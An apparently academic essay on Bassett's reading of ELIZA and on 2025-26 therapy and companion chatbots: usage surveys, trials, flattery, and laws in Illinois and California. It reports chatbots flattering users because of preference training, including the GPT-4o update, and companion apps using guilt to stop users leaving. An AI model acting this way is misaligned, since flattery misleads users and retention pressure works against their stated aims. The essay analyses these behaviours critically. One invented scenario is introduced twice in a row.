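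Bassett could reply that something less than therapy may still help. Since the 1980s, the psychologist James Pennebaker and others have run experiments in which people write about upsetting experiences without getting a reply, and on average the writers do slightly better afterwards. This makes her suggestion more plausible but ELIZA less special, since pen and paper might work as well. To find out whether the program added anything, someone would have to compare people who typed to ELIZA with people who wrote about the same things and got no response.

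The chapter contains no evidence of that kind. Bassett doesn't describe any user who learned something from ELIZA, and Turkle, who talked to the students, explained their behaviour differently. The gap is more noticeable because Kenneth Colby asked in 1966 whether a person could benefit from talking to such a program. Bassett never mentions Colby in the chapter, and his work is missing from the article's reference list.

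On this question Bassett is closer to Colby than to Weizenbaum, since she and Colby both think a person may gain something from a program that understands nothing. She would need to explain how the growth she has in mind differs from the improvement Colby wanted, and how anyone could recognise it.

There is also a problem with saying that ELIZA invites narrative, because only some of its scripts did. In *The Limits of Computation*, David Berry lists others that discussed the physics of a lift, the New England states and a paradox about a pole and a barn. People are unlikely to have confided in those. (Berry also quotes Weizenbaum as saying that he first thought of ELIZA as a barman. A barman script would probably have attracted plenty of stories.)

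Bassett explains the difference between ELIZA and DOCTOR at the start of the chapter, but this distinction weakens her claim that the program was in conflict with its own nature. The DOCTOR script was a list of patterns, like ELIZA's other scripts, and nothing in it conflicted with the code that ran it. If there was a conflict, it was between how the program worked and what people did with it. That conflict is still worth writing about, but describing it doesn't require attributing impulses to the computer.

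### Julie and Navi

Holohan and Müller (2024) share Bassett's hope, and in *Beyond humanism* they discuss a user who says a chatbot helped her, which Bassett's chapter does not. Julie, a woman in her late fifties in Tennessee, told her story to the podcast *Bot Love*. After an abusive relationship and several moves she was lonely and depressed, and she created a companion called Navi on the chatbot app Replika. She spent about six hours telling it her problems, and soon felt able to do small things again, such as mowing the lawn. Once, when a bear had broken in and tried to eat her guinea fowl, Navi made her laugh by proposing to jump on the bear and scream to catch it. About two years later she hardly used Navi any more.

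Julie knew all along that Navi didn't exist when her phone was off, so "delusion" is the wrong word for her. It is harder to say whether Navi made her better. She might have recovered anyway, and a podcast about people who form deep bonds with chatbots is unlikely to include users who tried one and lost interest. Holohan and Müller also concede that other people in the series had troubling experiences, and they name addiction, isolation and exposure to abuse among the dangers.

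Julie's experience of counselling counts against Bassett's version of the hope. She disliked it because counsellors "want you to figure it out for yourself", which is a fair description of Rogerian therapy. Navi seems to have helped her more by keeping her company and being silly than by reflecting her words back.

Holohan and Müller call Weizenbaum's position reactionary humanism. They think he was so anxious to keep people and machines apart that he never became curious about what ELIZA's users were doing. This criticism is fairer to his 1976 book than to his earlier work, because in 1966 he proposed experiments to study what users were doing, though he never ran them. He seems to have lost interest after deciding he already knew the answer.

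Holohan and Müller suggest replacing the idea of delusion with transference, the psychoanalytic term for a patient's projection of feelings about other people onto the therapist. A patient who treats her therapist as a distant, judgmental mother isn't deluded, and the therapist can use the reaction in the treatment. The comparison is helpful, but in ordinary therapy somebody notices the transference and works on it. They want human therapists to discuss their patients' chatbots with them, which would help only people who have a human therapist.

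### Stories about ELIZA, and limits on ChatGPT

Unlike Bassett, who is interested in the stories people told to ELIZA, Natale studies the stories people told about it. He finds two competing ones, that ELIZA shows how easily a simple program deceives people and that it shows computers can think. Weizenbaum wanted people to accept the first but found that many believed the second, so he redesigned the program to reveal its misunderstandings. Natale thinks anecdotes did much to spread the deception story because they are easy to remember and repeat. The secretary's request for privacy became a standard proof that people are gullible, although Turkle thought it might show users keeping up an illusion they wanted.

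Natale's approach is a useful check on Bassett, who relies on some of the same anecdotes. Her picture of ELIZA as a listener that helped people grow could be a third story of the same type. Without records of what users got out of their conversations, there is little evidence that it is more accurate than the other two.

Berry keeps Weizenbaum's demand for limits, which Bassett moves away from. In *The Limits of Computation* he applies it to ChatGPT, focusing mainly on what its interface hides. He compares it to ERMA, the cheque-processing system that Weizenbaum worked on at General Electric. ERMA still wasn't fully working when its makers showed it to the press, so they hid a programmer in a back room to cover the glitches. Berry argues that ChatGPT hides people too, because its answers draw on the writing of huge numbers of people who did not know about or agree to this use.

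He combines this with a complaint about gig workers, who serve customers through an app and can lose their jobs over one bad review. The complaint is serious, but gig workers work under bad conditions while the customer waits, whereas the people whose writing went into ChatGPT had already finished it, often years before. Berry's idea of a limit is clearer. He calls a problem uncomputable, in a political sense, when a society decides that computers shouldn't handle it, whether or not they could.

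His argument shows that Bassett's assemblage includes a program and a user but no owner. ELIZA's users were mostly at universities, and Weizenbaum had published the rules it followed. When someone confides in ChatGPT, a company owns the program and can change how it replies. Bassett takes commercial power seriously elsewhere in *Anti-computing*, but it plays little part in her hopeful reading of ELIZA.

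None of these writers discusses her reading. Natale's article appeared before the chapter, and neither Berry nor Holohan and Müller cite her, although she thanks Berry in the book as a member of the Sussex Humanities Lab, which she co-founded. Reviews of the book are also hard to find.

### Bassett on AI since the book

More recently, Bassett has been interested in machines that write. Her University of Cambridge staff profile lists current projects on AI and writing, artificial creativity and the politics of refusal. She told Cambridge Alumni Magazine that an AI able to write Shakespeare would be "deadly", and that she would prefer to see it produce something "fundamentally not human".

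Weizenbaum called machine intelligence alien as a reason to keep it away from human problems. Bassett is attracted by the same strangeness, at least in literature. Her hope in the 2021 chapter was different, because there she valued the program for what people said to it. She is still not enthusiastic about the industry. In the same interview she recalls that virtual space in the 1990s seemed to promise new kinds of literature and new forms of life, but that people got Facebook instead.

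## Chatbots and automated care in 2025 and 2026

Bassett published both texts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so what follows applies her distinction to systems she did not discuss. The distinction is between helping people pursue aims they set themselves, as Rogers hoped therapy would, and steering them towards aims set by someone else, as Skinner recommended. It is often unclear which of these a system does, because a person may use a chatbot for one reason while the company runs it for another.

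### How many people confide in chatbots

Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, in 16 countries, how they use AI. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier. In most countries, these users were more likely to rate the companionship as medium than as high or low, so infatuation is probably not typical.

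The figures for adults are lower. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026), 10 percent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for company. Among adults under 30, 20 percent used them for support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a higher figure for a broader question, with 27 percent of American adults online having some significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

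The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) appears to be wrong when he claims in *Warning* that therapy is the most common reason people use AI. In Gallup's survey, the most common use was looking things up, at 82 percent. In OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, published in September 2025, only about 2 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Still, Pew's 10 percent comes to more than 25 million Americans, a scale well beyond the "several hundred patients an hour" that Colby forecast.

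### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapist-patient dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half received Therabot with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and could keep using it for another four. The rest went on a waitlist.

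Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average falls of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, and people on the waitlist improved too. After four weeks, depression had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point questionnaire among Therabot users and by 2.6 points on the waitlist. Compared with the waitlist, Therabot's effects on the three conditions ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is substantial given that psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

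The trial's main weakness is that people on the waitlist got nothing and knew it, while the others had something to do every day, so the trial can't separate the benefit of Therabot from the benefit of regular attention. Heinz and colleagues say that the next trials need an active comparison. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies such as medical advice. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz says that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he describes a more limited role, in which the chatbot accompanies a patient between sessions through exercises that a therapist has set.

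A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), did include an active comparison. It split 147 adults into three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app that prompts people to describe their problem and what they hope for, then helps them find a small step towards it. The second talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third, a control group, received nothing. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups did better than the control group by nearly half a standard deviation (0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). On a second depression questionnaire, and on anxiety and well-being, neither did clearly better than the control group. The ChatMind group didn't do clearly better than the ChatGPT group on any measure, and only 39 percent of it finished all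 their sessions, against 62 percent of the ChatGPT group.

This is a pilot with small groups. The participants were not in psychiatric treatment, they knew which group they were in, and some came from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company. The nearly equal results are still interesting, because ChatMind has a therapeutic method and ChatGPT, used this way, has no particular one. As with ELIZA, nobody compared the results with those of people who wrote about their troubles and got no reply.

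The larger and longer trial found no clear benefit. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) describes 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a maternal health chatbot and half got a children's book every month. After a year, the groups differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points on a 27-point depression scale, differences that could easily be due to chance. The entry criteria Yesil lists didn't require participants to be anxious or depressed, so many may have had little room to improve. The trial is therefore better evidence about giving chatbots to everyone than about treating people who are ill.

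Pooled results fall between these trials. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises an analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter calculation could not rule out zero. The effect on anxiety was smaller and could also have been due to chance. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed participants beyond three months. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a separate analysis, found a larger effect on depression (0.40, from ten studies) and almost none on anxiety. A small benefit for depression seems likely, but it is unclear whether it comes from the therapy, the conversation or having something to do.

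Human therapists may not always do better than AI. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that social anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback as with human feedback, although participants had expected human feedback to help more.

None of these trials was designed to measure whether people became more self-directing, which was what Rogers cared about. The closest measure was the alliance questionnaire that Therabot's users filled in, which partly covers whether client and therapist agree on goals. Their scores were similar to those of patients in ordinary outpatient therapy. This is evidence in Therabot's favour, but a flattering chatbot might also score well.

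### Listening less than a therapist does

General chatbots are less Rogerian than their reputation as patient listeners implies. Scholich (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same two scripted problems to 17 licensed therapists and several popular chatbots. On average, therapists asked the person to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. Chatbots also reassured people eight times as often and wrote more than three times as many words.

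The chatbots date from May 2024, and the script couldn't answer anyone's questions, so it was an odd test of listening. Newer models may produce more questions. But Dolan (2026) reports a related weakness in the more recent *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, where chatbots showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. Many people open a chatbot because they want advice, and giving it isn't the same as steering them towards a stranger's goal. It becomes a problem when the chatbot gives advice before finding out what the person is trying to do.

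### Flattery and long goodbyes

Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions, usually by having people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers build a second model that predicts these preferences as a score, called a reward, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This procedure doesn't measure whether the person who liked an answer was better off a month later. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one, and that the models predicting their preferences sometimes scored such an answer higher too. A chatbot trained on enough of these preferences will tend to agree with people.

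It is tempting to describe this as Skinner's method applied to the user, but the training rewards the model. The users are closer to the experimenter handing out pellets, and the chatbot's behaviour is what changes. Praise from the chatbot may then encourage users to think or act in certain ways, but that is a second step, which needs its own evidence. The process also differs from a hypernudge. Training pools the reactions of a great many people before the conversation starts, while a hypernudge adjusts to one person as it goes along. (A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is somewhere in between.)

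The clearest example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes together had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

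This case doesn't fit neatly on either side of Bassett's distinction. The flattery didn't help users with their own aims, at least not those who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan. But it didn't serve anyone else's aims very well either, since OpenAI was embarrassed and withdrew the model. The company had chosen to count clicks, which led to flattery it hadn't intended.

Frances argues that chatbots built to validate whatever people say suit most users but endanger a minority, such as people with psychosis or thoughts of suicide. Frances adds that companies are rewarded for usage, not for safety or results, but acknowledges that these views rest mostly on intuition and experience. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review listed 22 kinds of harm and concluded that it is still unclear how often chatbots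 flatter users and how flattery affects them.

The evidence on companion apps is more direct. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular apps. In 37 percent of them, the app responded with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with American adults, people who got such replies chatted up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as people who got an ordinary farewell. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and didn't enjoy the chat more. One app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps don't have to use them.

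This is the best case for saying that a chatbot steers people towards an aim they don't share, because the user has just said they want to leave and the reply works against that. The study doesn't establish why the apps do it. Their makers may have tuned them to hold attention, or the models may have picked up this kind of reply from the fiction and chat logs they were trained on. The experiments measured extra minutes of chat, which doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

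### One complaint, three systems

Here is an invented example. At two in the morning a woman types "I can't sleep" to three systems.

Suppose a woman types "I can't sleep" to three chatbots. DOCTOR swaps the pronoun and prints HOW DO YOU KNOW YOU CAN'T SLEEP. A CBT chatbot asks when she went to bed and when she got up. She has been in bed for eight hours a night but asleep for only five, so it suggests spending less time in bed for the next two weeks, a standard technique for insomnia. A companion app tuned to increase the time users spend on it replies that it can't sleep either, and asks her to stay and tell it about her day.

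| System | Who sets the goal | What it records | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR | The woman, if anyone | Her words on the typewriter paper, and a counter that picks the next wording | The script has no definition |
| CBT chatbot | She asks for better sleep, and the designers decide how to measure it | Bedtimes, waking times and finished exercises | She sleeps for most of her time in bed, and can stop using the app |
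| Companion app | The company | The whole conversation, the hour, and which replies keep her typing | Longer sessions and more return visits |

The CBT chatbot steers the user far more than DOCTOR does, through what Bassett's 2019 article calls modulation. But the goal is roughly the user's own, and she can see it and reject it. That seems to matter more than how much the chatbot steers her.

The companion app is harder to defend, because if success is measured by time spent, its best result is a night when the user doesn't sleep. Its maker could answer that she wanted company at two in the morning and got it. That may be true, and she may still regret it the next day. A system that helps people with their own aims has to account for conflicts between those aims, and time spent reflects only the wish for company that keeps her awake.

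DOCTOR could still be the most useful of the three. If its silly question annoyed her into typing that she lies awake dreading work, she would have found something that a sleep diary might miss. Bassett hopes for this accident in her 2021 chapter, but nothing in the script makes it likely.

### The law on AI therapy

Frances wrote in August 2025 that nobody was really trying to regulate AI. That same month Illinois enacted a law that bans therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's written consent, for help with recorded sessions, but may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients therapeutically. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation. The law comes close to the limit Weizenbaum wanted, but it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that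 makes no such claim either, even if people discuss the same problems with it.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, deals more with how the product behaves. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must suggest a break at least every three hours. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which kept Skinner's pigeons pecking most persistently, but legislators removed this provision. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the company behind Character.AI, accusing it of failing to protect children. Federal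 rules for medical devices cover few of these products because, as Frances notes, companies market many therapy bots as wellness tools.

### Compared with what?

In February 2026 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published an article by the philosophers Şerife Tekin and Megan Delehanty on the potential harms of AI psychotherapy, along with replies. Tekin and Delehanty accept that too few people can get therapy and that chatbots might help. They worry that users will depend on chatbots, and that a program which can't reflect on itself may make a worse therapist. Ranisch and Meier point out that this second worry is about results, which puts Tekin and Delehanty nearer to Colby than to Weizenbaum. Tekin and Delehanty would apparently not object to a chatbot that could form a good working relationship with patients.

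Haneen Abu Ghanem and Dov Greenbaum object in *Against What Standard?* (2026) that critics compare chatbots with a skilled therapist whom most patients will never meet, when the realistic alternative is often a waitlist or no care at all. They add that critics expect perfection from AI, while states license human therapists without tracking their results. They conclude that regulators should consider the harm of keeping chatbots from people as well as the harm of letting people use them.

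Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23 percent of people with depression in rich countries, and 8 percent in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. This shortage makes the Therabot trial's waitlist control group look less like a flaw, since many of its participants would have been waiting anyway.

But "no care" is also becoming a less realistic comparison. Anyone with a phone can talk to ChatGPT for free, so a new therapy app has to do better than that, and ChatMind didn't. The argument also relies on averages. If Frances is right that most users gain a little and a few come to serious harm, an average can hide the harm. Therabot had staff watching for those few users, but a company competing with a free chatbot has a financial reason not to employ such staff.

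A waitlist comparison also doesn't address steering. A companion app might lift lonely people's mood more than a waitlist would and still be designed to keep them from logging off. Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum could, and probably should, count lost sleep and lost friends as harms, but few of the trials so far have followed participants long enough to measure them.
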